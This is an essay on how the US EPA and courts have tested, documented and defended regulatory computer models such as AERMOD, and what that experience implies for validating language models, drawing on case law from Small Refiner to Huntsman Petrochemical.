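# What regulators' experience of defending computer models implies for validating language models

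## Regulatory models, language models and the meaning of validation

A regulatory model is a computer model whose output a public agency uses to make or justify a decision. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses such models to estimate how much pollution a new factory will add to the air of a nearby town, how far a chemical will travel through groundwater, and what a limit on power-plant emissions will cost. It often has little choice, because nobody can measure the effect of a rule before it exists. But the rules cost money, and the companies that pay can challenge them with their own experts and lawyers, so the agency has to explain why anyone should trust the models' results. Over some fifty years of these disputes, regulators have developed practices for testing, documenting and defending models.

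A similar question now arises for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An agency may want to use one to sort public comments or summarise studies, or a company may build one into a product that a regulator oversees. In both cases, someone has to decide whether the model is good enough, and on what evidence. How much the older practice can help depends on how much the two kinds of model have in common.

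### The parts of a regulatory model

A regulatory model takes in data, transforms them using equations and assumptions, and produces an output that bears on the decision. *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual, 2010) defines a model as a "formal hypothesis about how the elements of a system are mathematically related". It is easy to forget that a hypothesis can be wrong when its output is given to several decimal places.

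Take AERMOD, the model EPA prefers for pollution close to its source. LADCO (2023), a consortium of air agencies around Lake Michigan, lists what a user has to supply: the rate of emission in grams per second, the dimensions of the chimney and of nearby buildings, the height of the surrounding land, and weather records that include wind, temperature and cloud cover. The output is a concentration of pollutant at each point on a grid around the source. In EPA's *Air Quality Dispersion Modeling Preferred and Recommended Models*, AERMOD appears as a "steady-state plume model", which means that it treats wind and emissions as constant within each time step and calculates how the smoke spreads as it drifts. AERMOD's own equations are long, but the textbook equation behind this family of models fits on one line. For a point on the ground directly downwind of the chimney,

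C = Q / (π · u · σy · σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

where C is the concentration, Q the rate of emission, u the wind speed and H the height of the plume's centre, while σy and σz measure how far the plume has spread sideways and vertically by the time it gets there. Double the emissions and the concentration doubles. A company that thinks the forecast too high knows where to aim: perhaps the chimney is taller than EPA assumed, or the wind records come from the wrong airport.

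Climate models work the same way on a larger scale. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius built an early one by solving equations for the balance of energy at the earth's surface. The arithmetic took months by hand, according to the National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), a report that EPA requested from the US National Academies. Modern versions take greenhouse-gas concentrations as input, add equations for the movement of air and ocean, and project temperatures decades ahead. EPA relied on a collection of these models, through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, when it proposed in 2009 to find that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

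EPA's Integrated Planning Model is an economic example. Its inputs include electricity demand and the generating plants available to meet it. The model calculates fuel use, prices and what plants will do about their emissions, on the assumption that the industry will meet demand at the lowest cost. EPA used it to predict how power companies would trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Its central assumption is about behaviour, and Wagner and colleagues point out that people's choices may not follow probabilities that stay stable over time.

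All of these parts involve judgement. Someone who models the water quality of a river has to decide whether flow, depth or oxygen drives the system, where and how often to measure the oxygen, and what mathematical relation to infer from the measurements. Some choices are matters of policy. If a chemical could plausibly sink through soil at several speeds, an agency whose job is to protect health may deliberately assume a fast one.

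The history of ozone control shows how much can depend on the input data alone. Ozone near the ground forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight with volatile organic compounds, which are vapours from sources such as fuel, solvents and trees. From the early 1970s to the early 1990s, model results favoured cutting the organic compounds, and EPA and Congress mostly took that approach, but ozone levels hardly responded. Modellers' emission inventories had left out vegetation until the late 1980s, and studies in California suggested that the inventories understated emissions of organic compounds by a factor of about two. Once researchers corrected the inventory for Atlanta and the southeastern states, controlling nitrogen oxides looked like the better course there. The National Research Council concluded that in ozone modelling the inputs often mattered more than the science inside the model.

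### From model to rule

The US Congress usually sets broad environmental goals and leaves the details to an agency. The Clean Air Act, for instance, requires EPA to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". EPA has to turn that phrase into a number, and the resulting rule binds companies much as a statute would.

Before it can issue the rule, the agency goes through notice and comment. It publishes the proposed rule with its basis, including any model behind it, and invites criticism. Anyone may respond, including a steel company with its own modellers, a university, or a person who lives next to the steelworks. Some commenters run rival models and send in the results. The agency has to consider the comments and answer the important ones.

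All these documents go into the administrative record, which is what the agency had before it when it decided. The record includes the studies, the description of the model, reports from outside scientists, the comments and the replies. If an affected party sues, the judges ordinarily work from this record instead of holding a new trial of the science. They ask whether the agency reasoned its way to the decision, a test known as arbitrary-and-capricious review. This matters to modellers because a good reason for trusting a model does little to help the agency if it thinks of the reason only after the decision.

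The White House budget office reviews expensive rules, and the agency must prepare a full analysis of costs and benefits for any rule with economic effects above $100 million a year. The National Research Council counted 4,088 federal rules published in fiscal year 2004, of which only 11 had such an analysis, six of them from EPA. Agencies also use models to plan, grant permits and set fines, and the procedure for these uses is lighter. A model that helps EPA choose its priorities may never be opened to public comment.

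### A language model in the same terms

A language model is a general-purpose AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Like a regulatory model, it has data, equations and an output, but its data enter at two different times.

The training data come first: a vast collection of web pages, books, computer code and other writing, which the makers cut into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The equations form a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Large models have many billions of them. For any run of tokens, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really did come next receive higher probabilities. In symbols, it lowers the quantity

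L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where xₜ is the token at position t, θ stands for all the parameters together, and the sum runs over the training text. The makers then train the model further, on sample answers, on people's ratings and on tasks that a computer can score, so that it follows instructions instead of merely continuing a text.

The second set of data is the prompt, which the user supplies and which consists of a question, some instructions and perhaps a document to work on. The network computes a probability for each possible next token. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most likely one.

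A language model's prompt corresponds to the emissions and weather for a particular case in AERMOD, its parameters to the coefficients in AERMOD's equations, and its sampled text to the concentration AERMOD calculates. Training resembles what environmental modellers call calibration, the tuning of a model's parameters until its output matches measurements. But the National Research Council describes calibration as tuning within a "physically defensible range". A hydrologist who can match the water levels in the wells only by assuming absurdly porous rock knows that something is wrong with the model. There is no equivalent warning for a language model, because nobody knows what value a given parameter ought to have.

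### Where the parallel breaks

The plume equation has a term for the wind, but no parameter in a language model represents anything as easy to name, so a critic who dislikes an answer cannot point to the faulty term.

Social scientists have met this difference directly because they now use language models for a job that ordinary models already did. An agent-based model simulates a population of individuals, each behaving according to rules, to see what the whole population does. Traditionally the modeller writes the rules, but in newer work a language model generates each individual's behaviour. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) explains that different rules can lead to the same overall pattern, a problem known as equifinality, but that when the rules are explicit a modeller can examine the candidates and reject some of them. The modeller loses this check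 when the behaviour comes from a network's weights and the wording of a prompt. A simulation can then get the totals right while getting the individuals badly wrong, and inspecting the mechanism will not expose the error. The paper calls the weights "uninspectable", which slightly overstates the problem, because anyone who has the file can read every number in it, though it is difficult to get from those numbers to a cause.

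Agencies already use many statistical models, which fit a curve to data and leave out the mechanism. When EPA reconsidered its limit for arsenic in drinking water, scientists disagreed too much about how arsenic causes cancer to model the biology, so they fitted several curves to cancer rates in 42 villages in southwestern Taiwan. The curves diverged badly at low doses, where the limit would have to be set, but all of them implied that the existing limit of 50 micrograms per litre was too risky, and in 2001 EPA lowered it to 10. So a missing mechanism does not disqualify a model. Unlike a network with billions of parameters, though, the arsenic curves were few and simple, and any competent statistician could refit them.

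Regulatory models and language models also differ in their outputs. AERMOD predicts a pollutant concentration, which an air monitor can measure. A language model produces whatever text the prompt calls for, so someone has to decide what counts as a correct summary, or a fair reading of a letter, before anyone can count its errors. Researchers often skip that step. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on simulations built with language models and found that 22 used subjective judgement as their only main method of validation, typically judging whether the results looked believable. Of the 35, 15 relied on such judgement entirely. These were academic simulations with unusually vague targets. An agency that asks a model only to mark each public comment as for or against a proposal has a clearly defined output, and its staff can check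 a sample by hand.

Designers normally build a regulatory model to answer a particular question, and that question limits where the model applies. Agencies sometimes use a model outside its application niche, the conditions for which it was designed and shown to be useful. A general-purpose language model has no such niche, because its makers release it without knowing most of the tasks it will perform. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends that researchers state the conditions under which their conclusions hold. This limits the claim instead of the model, which is probably the only option for a system with no designed purpose.

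### Why modellers came to doubt the word "validation"

By the 1990s many environmental modellers had grown wary of the word "validation". It had once had a narrow technical meaning, which was to tune a model on one set of measurements and then test it on a second set. It had also acquired a much broader one. The US Department of Energy, which was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a place to bury nuclear waste, defined validation as a determination that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". Much depended on that determination, because the waste would remain dangerous for thousands of years.

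Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that no one could ever establish that a numerical model of a natural system is true. They start from the idea of a closed system, in which nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Mathematical proofs are closed, but ordinary statements about the world are open. Their example is a promise to stay at home and work if it rains. It rains, but the speaker is out because of a death in the family. The promise was sincere but incomplete.

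A groundwater model is incomplete in the same way. Nobody has measured how easily water passes through the rock at every point. The existing measurements usually cover a much smaller scale than the blocks into which the model divides the ground, and the instruments rely on assumptions of their own. If the model fails a test, the fault may lie with the main theory or with any of these supporting assumptions, and there may be no way to tell which. If the model passes, the difficulty is worse, because a different model could have produced the same numbers, or two mistakes in this one could have cancelled out. Inferring from a good match that the model is true commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, as does finding the speaker at home and concluding that it must be raining.

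Errors in a model can cancel out in practice. The National Research Council reports that ozone models of the 1980s and early 1990s agreed well with measured ozone on any statistical test, but only because their errors tended to offset each other.

Testing a model on a second set of data does not validate it in the stronger sense either. Oreskes and colleagues observe that the model usually fits the second set poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again and the test becomes further calibration. Even a model that matches past data without such adjustment may not match later data. They cite a review of five groundwater studies in which researchers later compared forecasts with events and found that none of the five models had predicted accurately.

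"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (1994) argues that models can only be confirmed, and that confirmation comes in degrees. The more observations a model matches, and the more varied they are, the likelier it is that its basic conception is sound. The paper recommends that modellers describe a fit as good, fair or poor and stop calling models "valid". It describes a model's main value as heuristic, because a model helps people see what to study next and challenges what they already believe. It adds in passing that many artificial intelligence models are no doubt unverifiable too. The paper predates today's chatbots, but its reasoning also applies to them.

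The argument is logically hard to fault, but it is so broad that it gives little help to an agency that must choose between two imperfect models by a court's deadline. By the same reasoning, as the authors say, nobody can verify any scientific hypothesis. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some writers called validation essential and others called it impossible. They can hardly all have meant the same thing by it.

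One alternative is to ask only whether a model is good enough for a particular job. Oreskes and colleagues considered this and objected that somebody still has to decide how much accuracy is acceptable, and that a modeller whose model falls short can always propose an easier criterion. This objection seems to me stronger than the rest of their case. More data will not settle who should decide how much accuracy is enough.

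### Evaluation over a model's life

The National Research Council accepted the criticism in 2007 and built a procedure around the narrower question. Its committee preferred the word "evaluation" to "validation", partly because "validation" presupposes a good result and partly because it suggests a single act of approval. The committee treated a model as a tool for a task and asked whether it rests on generally accepted science and methods of computation, whether it does the job its designers intended, and whether it behaves roughly like the system it represents.

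The committee held that people should keep questioning a model through all four stages of its life: identifying the problem, forming a conceptual model (the basic picture of what affects what), building the computational model, and applying it. EPA had traditionally started at the third stage. By then a mistake in the conceptual model is hard to see, because reviewers tend to take that model for granted and check the calculations. The hydrologist John Bredehoeft estimated that new data had shown the conceptual model to be wrong in 20 to 30 per cent of groundwater analyses, an error that better calibration cannot repair.

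The committee therefore wanted a written evaluation plan for every regulatory model. The plan would state the intended uses, the data for testing, the people responsible, and the events that should prompt a major revision or a search for a different model. A page or two would be enough for a simple model. When the committee sampled EPA's own database of models, it found almost no such plans. It praised one exception, TRIM.FaTE, which tracks pollutants through the environment and living things. Its developers had published a plan and then reported the results. The committee declined to set one standard of acceptability for all models because they and their uses varied too much. It said that regulated companies and the affected public should join the scientists in evaluating a model and deciding what standard it must meet.

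The term "validation" is still in use. *Policy models for preventative interventions in cardiometabolic diseases*, a review of health-policy models, divides it into five types. *Modelling Exposure by Spraying Activities* prefers "evaluation", arguing that no set of experiments could cover every situation in which people use a spray. The older term does no harm if it means gathering evidence that a model is good enough for a stated use, without claiming to have proved the model true.

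A language model does not fit the four stages well. One company builds it, and another organisation identifies the problem and applies the model. The conceptual stage hardly exists, since no one maps out what affects what. This is a serious omission because the National Research Council wanted models to give the right answer for the right reason. It warned that a simple model "trained" on a limited set of observations could match them all and still fail on a case outside their range. Language models are complex and their training data are enormous, but users often do not know whether a new task lies inside the range of those data.

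### Two situations

Who must state a language model's use depends on the situation. When an agency relies on a model for its own decision, for example to extract results from hundreds of toxicology studies, the agency chooses the task. It can test the model on that task, put the test in the administrative record and respond to criticism of it. The agency is vulnerable, though, because it did not build the model and may be unable to inspect how it works. EPA has some experience of this problem because the Integrated Planning Model is also proprietary, although EPA can at least tell the public what that model minimises.

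In the other situation, a regulator has to judge a language model that a company builds or uses. Environmental law offers a partial precedent. Pesticide manufacturers send EPA their own modelling of health and environmental risks, and a company that wants to build a large new source of air pollution must submit modelling for state officials to review. For one permit programme, the Clean Air Act requires EPA to specify which models to use. But these models are evidence about something else, such as a pesticide or a factory, whereas a language model that a company sells is itself the thing being regulated. The regulator can ask for evidence about a specific use if the company sells the model for one purpose, such as drafting hospital discharge notes. If the company sells it for any purpose its customers can think of, the regulator has to choose which uses to examine, and customers will keep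 finding others.

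## How courts review a challenged model

In 1971 EPA had to decide which parts of the country most urgently needed cleaner air, but for many of them it had no measurements of exhaust pollutants. *Air Quality Modeling* (Kramer, 1979) describes how EPA used population instead, putting any urban area with more than 200,000 people in the top category and everywhere else in the bottom one. Providence, Rhode Island, went into the bottom category because its central section had 170,000 residents, although well over 570,000 people lived in the metropolitan area. Environmentalists sued, and in 1973 a federal appeals court sent the decision back. EPA had to classify Providence using newly found measurements or, if those fell short, explain its reasons for the cut-off.

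A year later another appeals court objected to EPA's forecast of sulphur pollution in New York. The forecast assumed that power plants upwind in New Jersey would switch from coal to oil, which looked unlikely in the middle of an oil shortage. The judges said EPA could still justify its approval of New York's plan by explaining why the assumption held, showing that the forecast's result did not depend on it, or rerunning the model with better assumptions.

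In both cases, the judges told EPA to explain itself and did not replace its answer with their own. American courts have mostly kept to that role since.

### The tests a court applies

Judges first decide whether they may hear the complaint. The agency's action normally has to be final and have direct consequences for whoever is suing, so courts usually can't review a model that EPA uses only to set its own priorities. McGarity and Wagner (2003), in *Legal Aspects of the Regulatory Use of Environmental Modeling*, describe a suit by tobacco interests over EPA's assessment of the risks of second-hand smoke. An appeals court dismissed it because Congress had given EPA no power to regulate indoor air and the assessment by itself didn't require anyone to do anything. People challenging a rule must also have raised their objection during the comment period, or they ordinarily lose the right to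 make it.

After this stage, the judges apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. They look for failures of reasoning, such as the agency ignoring an important part of the problem or explaining its decision in a way that the evidence contradicts. According to Kramer, the first court to review EPA's use of an air-quality model directly was the Fifth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, in *Texas v. EPA* (1974). It borrowed the test from a Supreme Court case about a motorway through a park.

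Judges are supposed to examine the facts thoroughly but leave policy to the agency, and a model mixes facts and policy. In *Problems in Judicial Review Arising From the Use of Computer Models*, Case (1982) expected that judges would sometimes have to defer less to agencies when a model was involved, and even substitute their own judgement where no policy was at stake. Courts could hire experts to help them do this.

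By contrast, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an agency's assumption in 1983, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once permanently buried, would release nothing harmful into the environment. Nobody had built such a repository, and the environmental groups that sued thought the assumption concealed a serious uncertainty. The Court upheld it because the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty, had used the assumption for a limited purpose, and had made cautious assumptions elsewhere in the same analysis. The Court said judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its own expertise at the frontiers of science.

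Courts defer to an agency's use of a model only if the model has a rational relationship to the situation to which the agency applies it. EPA failed this test in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), where it had used a model of drifting gas for a chemical that is solid at room temperature. A model can pass the test even if it is crude, and a challenger cannot defeat it by showing only that a better one is imaginable.

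The agency must also set out the model's assumptions and methods when it proposes the rule. If someone then challenges the method, the agency must provide what the courts call a "complete analytic defense". The D.C. Circuit took this phrase from a 1977 case about the Federal Power Commission. That court, the appeals court in Washington, hears most challenges to national environmental rules and has developed much of the law on models. An agency can defend a plume model one assumption at a time, but it is harder to say what a complete defence of a language model would contain.

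A vague complaint does not trigger the duty. In a 2001 case about smog that drifts across state lines, some factory owners told the D.C. Circuit that EPA's modelling did not account for their chimneys, which were lower than those of power stations and so might send less pollution to other states. They may well have been right, but they supplied no figures, and the court said that they could have.

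### Attacks that usually fail

McGarity and Wagner, two law professors at the University of Texas, reviewed court opinions from some thirty years of challenges to agency models, mainly EPA's, at the request of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. They divided each model into its data and its assumptions and sorted the cases by which part the challengers had attacked. They included only models that predict something about the natural world, not cost-benefit analyses or other economic models. They did not calculate a success rate, and their review does not cover rules that an agency weakened or dropped because it feared a lawsuit.

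McGarity and Wagner found that courts generally defer to an agency that explains its choices. Challengers attacked almost every part of almost every model, often on points that McGarity and Wagner call nitpicking, and most of these attacks failed. In the early suits over air models, for instance, challengers usually complained of large errors. Judges accepted that the errors existed and asked whether anyone had a substantially better model, which usually nobody did.

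Complaints about imperfect data also failed. When EPA issued guidance on water quality in the Great Lakes, industry objected that some of the limits for protecting aquatic life could be based on as little as one toxicity test on one species. The D.C. Circuit upheld the method because Congress had told EPA to set numerical limits without requiring it to wait for complete data. EPA had also used a mercury figure that it knew was out of date, because the science had changed shortly before a court-ordered deadline. The court accepted this too, noting that EPA had mentioned the new evidence and later allowed states to use the revised figure. When both sides had respectable experts, judges almost always declined to choose between them.

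The leading case on oversimplified models is *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). Refineries used to add lead to petrol to raise its octane rating. In 1982 EPA limited small refineries to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, the same limit as for large ones. Many small refineries lacked the equipment to raise octane in other ways, so EPA had to show that most of them could comply.

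EPA relied on a Department of Energy model that treated all the small refineries as one refinery, with their average costs, output and equipment. An average can meet the limit even when some refineries cannot. If one refinery can get down to 0.6 grams per gallon and another of the same size can only reach 1.6, their average of 1.1 meets the limit, but the second refinery cannot legally sell its petrol. The model avoided this problem by assuming that refineries could trade blending ingredients without limit and at no cost, which EPA's own contractor admitted was too optimistic.

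The court said it could reverse only if the model was "so oversimplified that the agency's conclusions from it are unreasonable". The small refiners had not challenged the averaging during the comment period, but the judges examined it anyway, because an agency must justify a vital assumption even if nobody objects to it. They treated it as a claim about the market and looked for evidence. Refineries already bought and sold blending ingredients, and seventeen of the small ones probably had to buy some to make saleable petrol, even at three or four grams of lead per gallon. EPA was also letting refineries that used less lead than the limit sell credits to those that used more, and it had seen similar markets develop under other programmes. The judges complained of having to "search for scraps of hard data", but they found this evidence sufficient and upheld the limit.

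In the same opinion, the court struck down a looser limit, an interim standard of 1.90 grams that was to take effect almost at once. EPA reasoned that small refineries already averaged 2.17 grams and could make up the difference by trading. But that average included businesses that only blend petrol. EPA's own figure for small refineries that process crude oil was 2.36, and the refiners argued that the correct figure was 2.50, which EPA did not answer. The record also contained nothing to suggest that a market in lead credits would "spring up overnight". The court therefore rejected the assumption that refineries could rely on trading the following week, even though it accepted the same assumption for the following July. Whether the simplification was reasonable depended on the evidence that it would hold at the time in question.

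### Attacks that succeed

In almost all the successful challenges that McGarity and Wagner found, someone had made a plausible, well-documented criticism and EPA had given a vague answer or none. Many of these challenges concerned whether a general model suited a particular chemical, place or industry. A challenger who could show that it did not had a good chance of winning unless EPA produced evidence in reply.

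*Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994) concerned limits on pollutants in sewage sludge spread on land. EPA knew that users applied heat-dried sludge at different rates from other sludge, but its calculation used one rate for both. EPA also assumed that a small child might swallow the sludge, although much of it went to places such as the strips between motorway lanes. EPA replied that the rulemaking was enormously complex and that it could not analyse every site separately. Even if this was true, the D.C. Circuit did not think it justified the numbers EPA had chosen.

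The 2001 smog case shows how this can happen even with a model the court approves of. In the D.C. Circuit's *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA*, states and power companies challenged limits on nitrogen oxides. EPA had given each state an emissions budget for the year 2007, and to calculate it the agency needed to know how much fuel the state's power plants would be burning by then. Its method amounted to

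H₂₀₀₇ = H₀ × (1 + g)ⁿ

where H₀ is the heat content of the fuel that the plants burned in 1995 or 1996, whichever was higher, n is the number of years from then to 2007, and g is an annual growth rate. EPA took g from its Integrated Planning Model.

Several states preferred their own forecasts, which showed faster growth, but the court sided with EPA because using one model treated all states consistently and the public had been commenting on that model for years. The problem was the growth rate, g. EPA had taken the model's rate for 2001 to 2010 and applied it to a period that began in 1996. If demand grew faster in the late 1990s than it would later, the forecast would be too low, and in some states it evidently was. By 1998, plants in Michigan and West Virginia were burning more fuel than EPA had forecast for 2007.

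EPA replied that the companies could buy extra allowances, that fuel use goes up and down from year to year, and that the errors would probably even out across the region. The judges answered that the companies would have to pay for the allowances, that a fluctuation between two years does not explain a decline over a decade, and that EPA had set the budgets state by state. They also noted that EPA had used a set of forecasts starting in 1996 to estimate what the rule would cost, but had never explained why it used different growth rates for the budgets. They sent the growth rates back to EPA for an explanation.

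### The outliers

McGarity and Wagner found exceptions to this pattern, with some courts more generous to the agency and others stricter. In *Small Refiner*, one of their examples of generosity, EPA never properly explained why it had picked 1.10 grams, and the judges pieced together an explanation for it from the record.

*Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) is at the other extreme. The Commission had banned a foam insulation from homes and schools because it gave off formaldehyde, which had caused cancer in rats. The Commission measured formaldehyde in homes, combined the measurements with the rat results in a risk model called Global 79, and estimated that someone who lived with the foam for nine years would face an added cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million. The Fifth Circuit overturned the ban. The judges wrote that relying on one experiment with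 only 240 rats was not good science, and that "to make precise estimates, precise data are required".

The court was right to criticize the sample of homes. Two-thirds belonged to people who had already complained about the smell, so the measurements probably overstated what a typical household breathed. But animal tests could not meet the court's demand for precision. At a risk of 51 in a million, an experimenter would expect one extra cancer in about 20,000 animals, and no laboratory can observe a risk that small directly. Researchers instead give high doses to a few hundred animals and use a model to estimate the risk at lower doses, which will always be imprecise. Taken literally, the ruling would have excluded most estimates of cancer risk from animal tests, even though other courts regularly accepted them.

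The statute accounts for some of this. It required the Commission to weigh benefits against costs and courts to look for "substantial evidence", which the Fifth Circuit read as requiring stricter review than usual. The agency's task can therefore affect how good its model has to be. But McGarity and Wagner also list possible outliers from the D.C. Circuit under ordinary review. In one, from 2000, EPA had set a goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water. It based the goal on a model in which risk is proportional to dose, so only a zero dose is safe. A panel of experts that EPA had convened concluded that chloroform was probably harmless at low doses. EPA wanted its Science Advisory Board to review that conclusion before acting on it, but the court refused to let the goal of zero stand in the meantime.

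McGarity and Wagner think an agency can do little about a panel of judges determined to overrule it. They are probably right, so losing a case is only weak evidence that a model was bad.

### Climate models in court

In 2007, a federal judge considered climate models in a full trial, *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*. Car makers and dealers had sued to stop Vermont from adopting California's limits on greenhouse gases from cars. They argued that federal fuel economy law overrode the state's rules, so the judge heard witnesses himself, over sixteen days, rather than reviewing an agency's reasoning from a written record.

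The car makers asked the judge to exclude the climate scientist James Hansen and other experts for the state as unreliable. He applied the usual test for scientific testimony, whose factors include whether others can test a method and whether specialists accept it, and let them testify. He then found the industry's forecasts of high costs and lost jobs unconvincing. He doubted its experts' assumptions about technology and noted that car makers had met demanding standards before. Because a trial judge must decide which witnesses to believe, he had to weigh rival models against each other, which judges reviewing an agency's rule say they will not do.

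The D.C. Circuit's 2012 decision in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* is an example of the more usual kind of review. States and industry groups challenged EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. They argued that the science was too uncertain and that EPA had handed its judgement over to outside bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The court rejected both arguments. It held that EPA had used published assessments as evidence and drawn its own conclusion from them, and that the agency did not have to prove established science again each time it took up a scientific question. EPA had also based the finding on the basic physics of heat-trapping gases and the record of past climates, as well as on models. This made the finding less vulnerable than the nitrogen-oxide budgets, which depended on one growth rate.

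EPA repealed the endangerment finding in February 2026, together with the greenhouse-gas limits for vehicles that depended on it. The repeal may never produce a ruling on climate models because, according to *The Legal Case Against the EPA's Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, the final rule relies on legal arguments and drops the attack on climate science that EPA made in its proposal. EPA argues, for example, that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution with local or regional effects, and that the agency must consider the cost and effectiveness of regulation before it finds a danger (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026).

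One part of the repeal does depend on analysis. EPA also argued that limiting vehicle emissions would be futile, and estimating how little the climate would respond requires some kind of model. On 29 July the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case over this analysis. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes their complaint that EPA replaced the analysis after the proposal with one built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". This is a standard objection that judges take seriously, although Menton, who supports the repeal, calls it trivial. It does not always succeed, as *Small Refiner* shows. EPA had filed some of its contractor's studies two days before it issued the rule in that case. The court called this "highly improper" but upheld the 1.10-gram limit because the refiners could not show that an earlier chance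 to reply would probably have changed it.

The case runs on two tracks, one led by health and environmental groups and the other by states and local governments, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). It has moved slowly. Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026) reports that in April the court postponed the main briefs until it had dealt with preliminary motions. By mid-August, six months after the first suit, the court had still set no timetable for those briefs, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, a website that also favours the repeal.

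### Do economic models get a harder look?

People usually cite *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) as the example of stricter review. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. The law required the Commission to consider the rule's effect on efficiency, competition and the raising of capital, and it predicted that the rule would improve boards and raise the value of companies. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. The court said the Commission had relied on two unpersuasive studies and too readily dismissed others with contrary results. It also faulted the Commission for not estimating what companies would spend on fighting nominees they did not want, although commenters had raised the question.

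Some of this is the familiar fault of not answering criticism. But the judges also assessed the quality of the studies, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that courts do not decide between experts. They might well not have done so if the studies had been about fish.

In *Zero Zone v. Department of Energy* (2016), another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, was much more deferential. Manufacturers of commercial refrigerators had challenged new energy-efficiency standards, including the department's model of what more efficient designs would cost. They also challenged its use of the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, which comes from models that link the climate and the economy. They said the department had counted global benefits but only domestic costs. The court upheld the standards, finding it enough that the department had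 responded to the criticisms and given reasons for its choices, even though this statute, like the one in *Gulf South*, required substantial evidence.

The environmental cases do not show a separate rule for economic models either. The test that courts now apply to models of the atmosphere comes from *Small Refiner*, which concerned an economic model of refineries. (McGarity and Wagner discuss the case at length even though they chose to leave out economic models, which suggests that the line is hard to draw.) In *Appalachian Power*, the D.C. Circuit said it made "little difference" that EPA's projections depended largely on economics, because an agency's expertise includes predicting the market it regulates.

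The doctrine is the same, and there are too few cases to tell whether judges apply it more strictly in practice. If they do, there are two likely reasons. First, a statute that requires an agency to weigh costs and benefits gives challengers more to attack, and McGarity and Wagner found courts less deferential under such statutes. Second, economic forecasts are easier for a judge to check. Few judges can tell whether a model has ozone chemistry right, but anyone can see that a forecast for 2007 is too low if the actual figure had already passed it by 1998.

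### Deference after Chevron

From 1984 to 2024 American courts also deferred to agencies on some questions of law. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Deference to an agency's technical judgement is a separate doctrine with a different basis, and the Court noted in *Loper Bright* that review of agencies' fact-finding remains deferential.

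Two D.C. Circuit decisions on either side of that date look much alike. The earlier is the D.C. Circuit's *Midwest Ozone Group v. EPA* (2023). EPA needed to know which places would have too much ozone in 2021, so that it could impose limits on the states upwind. It had measurements from 2016 and a full photochemical model, which simulates the reactions that form ozone, for 2023. It had no model run for 2021 and, with a deadline in July of that year, little time to make one. So it drew a straight line between the two:

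C₂₀₂₁ = C₂₀₁₆ + (5/7) × (C₂₀₂₃ − C₂₀₁₆)

where C is the ozone concentration at a given monitor. A monitor that measured 80 parts per billion in 2016, with a forecast of 73 for 2023, would get 75 for 2021.

The Midwest Ozone Group, an association of companies and trade bodies, called this a shortcut. Ozone formation is not linear, and the group submitted data suggesting that the method made the 2021 figures too high. The court replied that it had "never required EPA to use a particular modeling method". EPA had checked its straight-line method against two other estimates of 2021 emissions and got consistent results. The group had not shown that a full model run would have changed which states had to act. This was probably decisive, since a court has little reason to intervene over an error that changes no state's obligations.

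The later decision is *Huntsman Petrochemical v. EPA*, from August 2024, about six weeks after *Loper Bright*. It concerned ethylene oxide, a gas emitted by chemical plants that EPA regards as a cause of cancer. A law firm's MGKF Litigation Blog summarises the dispute. EPA had fitted several statistical curves to 17,000 data points on workers' exposure and cancer, and chosen among them partly by measures of fit and partly by eye. The companies preferred a model from Texas's environmental agency. The court reviewed each step of EPA's analysis and upheld it with the same "extreme degree of deference" as before. EPA had spent eighteen years on the assessment, outside scientists had reviewed it, and the agency had answered the companies' criticisms.

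Neither the parties nor the judges in *Huntsman* mentioned *Loper Bright*. The case therefore shows that the court kept to its usual approach, which is weaker support for that approach than a ruling that *Loper Bright* allows it.

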